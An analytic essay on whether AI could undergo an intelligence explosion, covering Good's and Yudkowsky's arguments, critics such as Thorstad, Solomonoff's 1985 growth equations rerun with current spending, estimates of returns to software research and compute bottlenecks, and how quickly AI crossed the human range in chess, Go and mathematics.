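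Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats the problem as one of investment. A mind that becomes more capable can use its extra ability to improve itself further, and he asks how large the return is. He describes three possibilities, which he calls the intelligence fizzle, combustion and explosion.

In the fizzle, each further gain takes exponentially more work. If improvement equals the natural logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement. Adding these to the original 1,000 raises the next return only to 6.915, so reinvestment achieves practically nothing. In the combustion case, machines speed up growth gradually as they take over more of the world's work. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, any one AI is small compared with an economy of billions of people,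 and for some time AI would improve mainly through that economy's efforts.

Yudkowsky bases his argument for an intelligence explosion on human evolution. Our ancestors did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as they had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence doesn't seem to have become drastically harder to improve. People have since invented farming, science and computers, but haven't been able to use them to make their own brains larger or faster. An AI could improve itself in this way, so he expects its growth to be much faster than ours.

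The point about reinvestment is good, and economic history can't have tested it. The evolutionary evidence is weaker, as Yudkowsky partly concedes by calling his summary of it "incredibly oversimplified". It covers only the climb to human level, so it isn't direct evidence of how hard further progress would be. Natural selection also works very differently from an engineer, so a step that was easy for one may be hard for the other.

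Any claim about proportional gains also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it, because exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

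Ord's discussion of chess ratings weakens part of this. Elo ratings are logarithms of players' strength, so every 400 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade can correctly be described as improving linearly by its rating or exponentially by its odds. A straight line on a chart of chess ratings is therefore poor evidence of diminishing returns, though this doesn't explain away the weather forecasts. Chalmers accepts that rescaling would defeat his own argument too, and restricts the argument to measures that match our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

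### Faster thinking and the limits of intelligence

Speeding up a mind may not make it more intelligent. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives the example of a dog, which will never beat a decent human player at chess however fast it thinks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises his objections.

Hutter makes the same distinction more carefully. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times as fast, the inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to have slowed down. If the thinker speeds up but its surroundings don't, it can reflect for longer on each observation and should make better decisions. But it receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, so the benefit may run out.

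Walsh's dog example is a fair objection to anyone who treats speed and intelligence as the same thing. It weakens Good's argument much less, because a machine that can already design computers, as no dog can at any speed, would do more in a year if it thought faster. Chalmers falls back on this point, saying that a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the effects of an explosion. Ord adds that research at ten times the normal speed would produce a decade of progress every year, which could be dangerous even if the underlying curve kept its shape.

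Walsh also asks why human level should be special. The best answer is that people currently do the research, so machines can start to replace them at roughly that level. But machines can take over some research tasks much earlier than others, and Chalmers agrees that the loop could in principle begin with a system well below human level. Good's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a sharp change exactly at human level.

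Intelligence may also have a maximum. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy that no amount of intelligence can improve on. Chess has one too, although finding it would take an impractical amount of computing. Hutter supports a formal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and under that definition there is a most intelligent possible agent. A program could approach this limit without an intelligence explosion.

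A ceiling on intelligence matters to Good's conclusion only if it is fairly close to human level. Hutter doubts that it is, because dogs are more intelligent than worms, people are more intelligent than dogs, and nothing suggests the series ends with people, though he admits he can't rule it out. Ord thinks people often picture an intelligence explosion continuing to the limits of intelligence, when it could stop much sooner because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data. Good's "far behind" could therefore describe very different gaps between machines and people, depending on where the explosion stopped.

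### Harder ideas and slow factories

Thorstad's main case against an explosion doesn't depend on any particular version of the argument. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

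One critic of Good's argument compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easy discoveries are made first and later ones take more work. For example, a billion dollars of research produced over forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He thinks replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem. He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest doesn't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast, and new hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, which take time to build. Eventually, physical laws also limit progress, since transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms.

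These are strong reasons to reject "unquestionably", but they don't establish that growth will slow down from the start. A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, points out that progress can accelerate even if every doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, as long as the machines' research output grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, but the improved machines work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes nine months and the one after that just under seven. If each doubling takes three times as much work, the intervals lengthen instead, to 18 months and then 27. So the fishing analogy may be right that improvements get harder to find, but whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly they get harder and how much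 faster the improved machines work.

The bottleneck argument has a similar weakness. A tenfold limit on speed rules out growth towards infinity but still allows Ord's decade of progress in a year.

Readers of the digest also disputed the word "sustained". One asked why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. The answer was that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents. Thorstad can fairly test the hypothesis as Chalmers and others state it, with machines as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. But evidence against that hypothesis is much weaker evidence against a smaller explosion that stops at several times human ability.

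Past trends are evidence about whether growth will last, but they can't settle the question for either side. Thorstad is right that Chalmers can't infer lasting growth from one early success. Ord shows that the problem is more general, because the long-run outcome depends on the whole relationship between ability and further improvement, and any measurement covers only a short stretch of it. Whether gains are rising or falling today, the trend might later reverse.

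### Are the problems simply too hard?

Another objection comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, the work grows as steeply as it did in the searches that early AI programs could not complete. If the tasks that matter are like this, a superintelligent machine might achieve little more than we do.

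*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, breaks the objection that computational complexity limits AI into a chain of premises and argues that nearly all of them are doubtful. Complexity theory's most discouraging results usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a hard problem, for instance, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1.9 million places within 0.05 per cent of the best possible length. A machine can also use more hardware or run many copies of itself.

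Small advantages can also have large effects. Based on its 2016 rating, the chess program Komodo would be expected to score 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at his best. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, used a related argument against Chalmers, claiming that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that greater intelligence doesn't require a different class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same one, so machines far more intelligent than Einstein could belong to it too.

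These replies are convincing against the claim that AI can't have large effects, but Good's argument also requires each machine to be able to design a better one. The writer Ramez Naam applied the complexity objection to that requirement. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Naam at least compared the machine with the entire team, which Good did not. But Branwen objects that the result makes no sense, because the AI could copy itself and produce a successor as intelligent as itself.

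The calculation also contradicts its own starting point. In Naam's example, a team with an intelligence of 1 builds a machine with an intelligence of 2. If we keep his square rule and give every designer the same amount of time, a machine at 2 can build one at 2.8, which can build one at 3.4, then 3.7, and so on towards a limit of 4. The gains roughly halve each time, much as in the second column of the table above. Naam was right that this process doesn't run away, but it approaches four times the intelligence of the whole team.

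That limit assumes that the hardware never improves. If each generation can also use twice as much computing power as the one before, and so do twice as much design work, the sequence becomes 2, 4, 8, 16, and the gains don't shrink. But factories have to produce the extra computing power, and if they take two years to double it, each generation takes at least two years.

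## Solomonoff's equations for runaway growth

Solomonoff based his forecast on the idea that if each generation of machines needs more computing power than the last, progress depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. He expected artificial researchers to help make computers cheaper, so that the same money would buy ever more artificial researchers. Because he expressed this in equations, we can check his arithmetic and run his model with today's prices and budgets.

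### The milestones

Solomonoff listed seven milestones, lettered A to G. Only the first was in the past when he wrote in 1985.

| Milestone | What it requires | His estimate of the wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 | Already past |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including learning and the invention of new concepts | 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
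| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | With D, perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Same as C |
| E | Problem solving near human level in fields such as mathematics, science and industry | A few years after C and D |
| F | A capacity near that of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
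| G | A capacity many times that of the community | About 11 years after F |

Solomonoff thought B was the main bottleneck because too few people were working on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, was drawing graduate students away from it. He allowed that someone might build something superficially like E without a theory by running many expert systems on a very fast computer. But he suspected much human thinking is unconscious and works differently from the conscious reasoning that expert systems copy. Language models have since reached D by learning from examples, a method he considered essential.

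Solomonoff's estimates of the time needed to reach milestones B to E are guesses about research, much like those of the earlier forecasters, but he calculated the step from F to G.

### Two equations

Two quantities change over time in the model. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, in units where the human community alone is 1. The second, x, is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. With t as time in years, Solomonoff wrote:

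dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more.

The second equation describes how quickly computing gets cheaper. The rate of change of ln x, the natural logarithm of x, is the relative growth rate of x, and Solomonoff made it proportional to the number of researchers. In 1985 the price of computing was halving about every four years, so he set the constant A to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. If machines double the number of researchers, the price halves every two years.

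Dividing the first equation by the second gives dc/dx = R/(A × c). Adding up the changes from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives (c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1). We can then replace x in the first equation:

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The c² makes the growth hyperbolic, with each doubling eventually taking half as long as the last. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version in which machines do all the research. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, and computing power becomes infinite after four years.

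To find the time to infinity, T, we add up the time needed for every small increase in c, from 1 upwards. When R is greater than A/2 (about 0.087), the result is:

T = 2 arctan(√(2R/A − 1)) / √(A(2R − A))

For smaller R, a logarithm replaces the arctangent.

| R | Solomonoff's printed T | Exact T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

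The printed values are all too high by about a tenth of a year. Solomonoff probably solved the equation numerically in small steps, which tends to lag behind a curve that keeps getting steeper. The error does not affect his forecast.

A much bigger problem is that every positive value of R leads to infinity, which is a sign that the equations leave out something important. Spending less, short of spending nothing, can only delay the explosion. Cutting the budget to a tenth delays it by at most about 13 years, the time human researchers alone would take to make computing ten times cheaper.

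### Infinity in 2036

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. He took ten thousand such machines to be equivalent to the computer science community, so matching it would have cost 100 billion dollars. With the price halving every four years, the same machines would cost about a thousandth as much in 2025, or 100 million dollars. He started the model in that year. If ten million dollars is spent each year, R equals 0.1 and the model reaches infinity 11 years later, in 2036.

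These hardware dates apply only if researchers have reached the software milestones by then, and by Solomonoff's own ranges that could take until well after 2025.

The growth in this forecast comes very late:

| Years after the start | Size of the community | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.1 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | 1 year |
| 10 | 12 | 4 months |
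| 10.9 | 118 | 12 days |

In Solomonoff's equations, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold, about one more year to reach a hundredfold, and six more weeks to become infinite. Solomonoff didn't believe it would become infinite, because infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He predicted only growth of at least a hundredfold, which he called milestone G. Even hundredfold growth requires a dollar to buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start, which would bring the price of a brain-equivalent machine down to little more than a dollar.

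He also identified the weakest assumption, that computing would keep getting cheaper. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had each kept the trend going, and he could see several more technologies coming. For technologies nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Solomonoff added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. The hardware for one brain might cost three to ten times as much as he had said, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. He also thought he had overestimated, by at least as much, how large a machine would be needed to match the community. His reason was that two scientists can share only what they can put into words, while the parts of one large machine would have full access to each other. He expected the two errors to partly cancel out, but gave no evidence for the second.

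### The model with today's numbers

Solomonoff expected brain-equivalent hardware to cost about $10,000 in 2025. If Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's capacity is right, the actual price at the end of that year was about $11,000. But the $10 million budget Solomonoff assumed was much too small. Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 works out at nearly $40 billion a year, about 4,000 times as much.

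At $11,000 each, ten thousand brain-equivalent machines cost $110 million. Anthropic's spending therefore makes R about 360. If the leading developers together spend roughly $110 billion a year, R is about 1,000.

| Yearly spending | Price per brain | R | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (Solomonoff's assumption) | $10,000 | 0.1 | 11 years |
| $40 billion (one developer) | $11,000 | 360 | 3.3 months |
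| $110 billion | $11,000 | 1,000 | 2 months |
| $110 billion | $1.1 million (top of Carlsmith's range) | 10 | 19 months |
| $110 billion | $110 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 100,000 | 6 days |

Much of this spending goes on serving customers, and not all of it buys chips. Leaving some of it out changes the time to infinity less than proportionally, because when R is large the time depends on the square root of R. Using only a quarter of the money doubles the time from two months to four. Counting a million computer scientists instead of ten thousand gives 19 months, the same as the higher price in the fourth row.

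Spending has been high for months, and the price of computing hasn't collapsed. The simplest explanation is that brain-equivalent hardware isn't enough to do a researcher's work. Solomonoff's model assumes machines that have reached milestone E and can do a computer scientist's work, whereas today's systems can do only part of it. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. The lack of runaway growth is therefore evidence against forecasts that equate hardware with researchers, but it doesn't refute the conditional forecast of what would follow if machines could do the whole job.

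However, Solomonoff's model would fail even with perfect artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer could run about 20 million of them, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divide the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10¹³, by the roughly 500,000 that AI models each produced when working on AI research problems for up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

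In Solomonoff's units, 20 million researchers make c equal to 2,000, so his equations imply that the price of computing would halve every 17.5 hours. It couldn't fall that fast, however clever the researchers were, because making the chips would still take time.

### What the equations leave out

In Solomonoff's second equation, a community of a given size improves computing at the same rate however much it has already discovered. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued in 2020 that ideas get harder to find. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examined the Bloom team's data for the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, research input grew by 5.15 per cent a year and productivity by 1.41 per cent. Research input therefore grew nearly thirtyfold, while productivity grew about 2.5-fold. If productivity had followed Solomonoff's equation, its growth rate would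 also have risen nearly thirtyfold.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, agree that research effort in agriculture has risen much faster than productivity, but deny that this shows researchers have become less productive. Erdil and colleagues found that the US figures are only weak evidence that the measured research affected productivity at all. The research and productivity series rise so closely together that 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more researchers from that of ideas becoming harder to find.

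These are good reasons to distrust any precise estimate from the US data, but they don't restore the case for Solomonoff's equations. If adding human researchers has no clear effect on progress, adding artificial ones won't cause runaway growth either.

The model also leaves out experiments. In AI, these take large amounts of computing power, leaving less for running artificial researchers. Solomonoff also assumed that every discovery would make computers cheaper immediately, with no wait for new factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for fixed lags of a few years before extra research effort produces technological progress.

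Such a lag removes the infinity. Ord shows that if each trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, so this result doesn't show that it will be gradual.

### When does research speed itself up?

Most recent models avoid the factories by keeping the hardware fixed. They ask whether AI could improve its own software quickly enough to cause a "software intelligence explosion", and they use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the whole economy:

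growth rate of S = θ × E^λ / S^β

Here S is the quality of the software, often measured by how little computing it needs for a given result, and E is research effort. The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 1, doubling the quality of the software halves the rate at which the same researchers can improve it further.

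If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many artificial researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so it rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research, and growth accelerates only if r is above 1.

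If λ is 1 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year, the results are:

| β | r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 years | 4 years | Growth fades |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | Infinity after about 3.4 years |

Solomonoff's second equation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. This makes r infinite, which is why even a tiny budget leads to infinity in his model. If we add the missing exponents to his equation for the price of computing and change nothing else, the model reaches infinity only when λ is greater than β, so his conclusion depends on a quantity he never estimated.

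### Estimates of the returns

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of output by that of research input. For the US economy this gives 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. But this method can be badly wrong. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, became 55 per cent more efficient a year while its developers increased their testing by 23 per cent a year, which gives an estimate of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to the same data and got 0.83, on the other side of the threshold.

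For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress and measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later made similar estimates for three areas of AI, which they explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

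| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

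The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and the first six rows come from Erdil and colleagues. Most of the central values for software are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. The highest estimate is one of the least reliable. Erdil and colleagues took a paper's remark that better algorithms had helped SAT solvers at least as much as better hardware, and converted it into a doubling of efficiency every two years.

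A count of papers about language also misses some of the research that improved language models, because they borrowed important techniques from computer vision. The true r could be lower or higher, depending on whether the missing research grew faster or slower than the research in the count.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Chan and colleagues calculated how fast this might happen after full automation if nothing else slowed progress. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

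This calculation calls for caution because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers immediately makes progress more than twice as fast. Many models rule this out, since extra researchers tend to get in each other's way. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years. The calculation also has the same weakness as Solomonoff's, because if continued, it reaches infinity within two months of the tenfold point. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints make this impossible, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits.

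The equation also describes only smooth growth, whereas software sometimes improves in jumps. Stockfish's efficiency rose abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues had to add random jumps to their model to fit this, and jumps that large were still rare in their simulations. So we can use r to judge whether a trend is likely to bend upwards, but it is little help in predicting a single discovery that breaks the trend.

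### Can researchers do without more computing power?

These estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly acquiring hardware. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the extra experiments that this hardware made possible, but in a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed.

Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for this with data from OpenAI. Each year from 2022 to 2025, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models improved about threefold. They estimated that computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending and weighted it accordingly. This puts r at about 0.96 when both inputs grow. If only the number of researchers grows and computing stays fixed, r falls to a third of that value. The same correction reduces even the estimate of 1.9 for language models to about 0.6.

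The size of the correction depends on the weights. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives labour a weight of 0.7, roughly its share of research spending. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then raise research effort 25-fold, compared with less than fivefold under Ho and Whitfill's weights.

Both calculations assume that extra labour always helps at least a little. Economists also use formulas in which the scarcer input eventually sets a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note from Forethought, shows that under one such formula an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The formula gives this figure if labour and computing start with equal weight, and about eightfold if computing starts with two-thirds of the weight.

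Even a 30-fold speed-up would mean two and a half years of progress in a month. Whether the speed-up has any limit depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power with thought, for example by choosing their experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If this elasticity is above 1, labour can keep replacing computing power and the usual condition on r applies. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing power eventually limits research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, and if they did, human researchers alone could have set one off.

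Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. But testing an idea for a large model may require a large experiment. When they counted experiments near the size of the best current models instead of raw computing power, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

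The second result is less informative than it looks. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and data in which an input never changes can't show much about how well labour replaces it. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The first result avoids this problem but ignores the growing size of the models.

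The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. The transformer is a discouraging example because its advantage over the older design was modest in small tests and grew with scale. Epoch AI points out that such innovations make a software intelligence explosion harder, but also that earlier studies underestimated how fast software was improving, which makes an explosion more likely. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and note that better methods of extrapolating from small experiments might avoid the bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would provide much better evidence than 27 observations from four companies.

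### More researchers or better ones?

Another problem with Solomonoff's ten thousand machines is that his model, like most recent ones, treats many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

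Tadepalli divides progress into efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more tasks. Growth accelerates only if the returns to both are above 1.

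Tadepalli estimated capability from the time a skilled person needs for the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest.

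The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, and including it would lower the 49 per cent probability. The finding about efficiency is more useful because it shows which measurement would do most to settle the question.

Like the shrinking gains in Good's argument, returns below 1 don't rule out a sudden advance, because automation could raise the rate of progress all at once. Suppose software quality has been doubling every year, automation suddenly makes progress ten times as fast, and r is only 0.5 (λ = 0.5, β = 1). Growth starts slowing immediately and falls back to its old rate after about two and a half years. But software improves 20-fold in the first year alone, which would have taken more than four years on the old trend.

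## How fast machines have gone from human level to beyond it

Machines could surpass people quickly even without a feedback loop if the human range is narrow. The human range is the span of ability at a task from a novice to the best human expert. It looks wide to us because we usually compare people with one another, but it might be a small part of a much longer scale. If so, a machine improving at an ordinary pace would soon go from worse than a beginner to better than everyone.

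Turing expected machines to surpass people before long, and thought intellectuals would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the standard the machines set. Good guessed that doubling the cost of an ordinary human-level machine would probably make it ultraintelligent. In the 1962 forecast that Muehlhauser quotes, he said a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. According to the *Life* quotation that Minsky disowned, a machine would take a few months to go from average intelligence to genius.

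Good reasoned from evolution that the main problem was perhaps to build something as intelligent as a small lizard. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, he wrote, but "only a million of those years were spent in human form". Good's claim about cost and Turing's claim about time need separate tests because either could be true without the other.

### Games and photographs

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has estimated when machines entered and left the human range at several tasks.

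| Task | Beginner level | Top of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the best measurements because players have Elo ratings. A beginner has about 800 points, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program played at about 800 in 1957, and the program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, above the highest human rating. AI Impacts doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov as the end point because winning one match doesn't show that a player is stronger overall.

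Chess programs therefore gained about 43 points a year on average. At that pace, a program would take 32 years to get from the level of an average player to 2,882, the highest rating any person has achieved, and 16 years to get there from professional level. Programs reached 3,558 in 2020, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006, so they moved beyond human level at about the same speed as they had approached it. The 1957 rating comes from an unsourced graph in one of Moravec's books, but an error of a few hundred points would not change the result much.

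The dates for draughts are less certain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) takes Samuel's televised demonstration in 1956 as weak evidence that his program had reached beginner level. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the greatest player of the time, before illness forced him to withdraw. Tinsley was far stronger than even his closest rivals, so the crossing from beginner to champion level would look shorter without him.

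Go programs took over thirty years to cross the human range, then quickly moved beyond it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2017 because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. By October, a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten him. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, which would take chess programs about eight years at their average pace. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

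Only image recognition seems to support the idea that the range of human performance is narrow. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which the player may guess five categories for each photograph and scores if one of them is right. Five untrained volunteers scored a median of 81 per cent, and the better of two trained people scored 94.9 per cent. Programs' scores rose from 84.7 per cent in 2012 to 95.5 per cent in 2015. But hardly anyone practises this task, and the trained people had prepared with only a few hundred pictures. Programs would also have crossed the human range in chess much sooner if the best human player had had only a month's practice.

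### Technical tests and mathematics

Language models can attempt thousands of different tasks, so measuring how quickly they crossed the human range requires some way of combining the results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. It gives each model a single number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

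score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The researchers choose the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the available results, so they can compare two models that never took the same test.

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to this scale by treating each group as if it were a model. It found each group's scores on technical and scientific benchmarks, then worked out when the best AI models reached the same level.

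| Group | Position on the scale | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (highly educated, but in another field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027, if the trend continues |

By this measure, models took 29 months to go from an average person to an expert and would need just under five years to cross the whole range. An expert is as far from a top performer as from an average person, so the upper part of the human range isn't narrow on this scale.

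The top group's position is the least certain because it depends on just two scores, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who took a mathematics test, and one from the best player of a geography game. Most of the other groups have only two to four scores each.

In mathematics, models have moved faster than the projection. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. When its hardest section, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6 per cent, according to the newsletter Latent Space. About 40 outstanding undergraduates and specialists, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, solved 35 per cent of a set of FrontierMath problems between them.

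Under the formula above, steady progress produces leaps in score like the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months once a model's capability gets close to the benchmark's difficulty. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano solved 8 per cent of a FrontierMath set in one test, and GPT-5 mini solved 19 per cent in another. The two models were only about three points apart on the index, and the best models gain that much in under three months.

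Solving open problems is better evidence of ability beyond the human range, since nobody had solved them before. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, although a mathematician disputes the credit for the method. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was found in November with the help of AI.

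Some of these successes took many programs working together, so they don't compare one person with one machine. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, or about a century of working time for one agent.

Machines reached the average person's level on technical tests three to four years before they began solving problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, and they reached expert level a year to a year and a half before. The forecast quoted in *Life* was therefore several times too fast even for mathematics, where progress has been exceptional, and progress in games took decades longer. Turing's "not long" describes mathematics fairly well, but he gave no figure that could be tested against the record in chess.

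### What doubling the cost buys

Good's claim about cost is easier to test. Developers have found that a language model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as they increase training compute, a pattern called a scaling law. Each doubling of compute brings a modest improvement, so reaching a much higher level this way takes many doublings.

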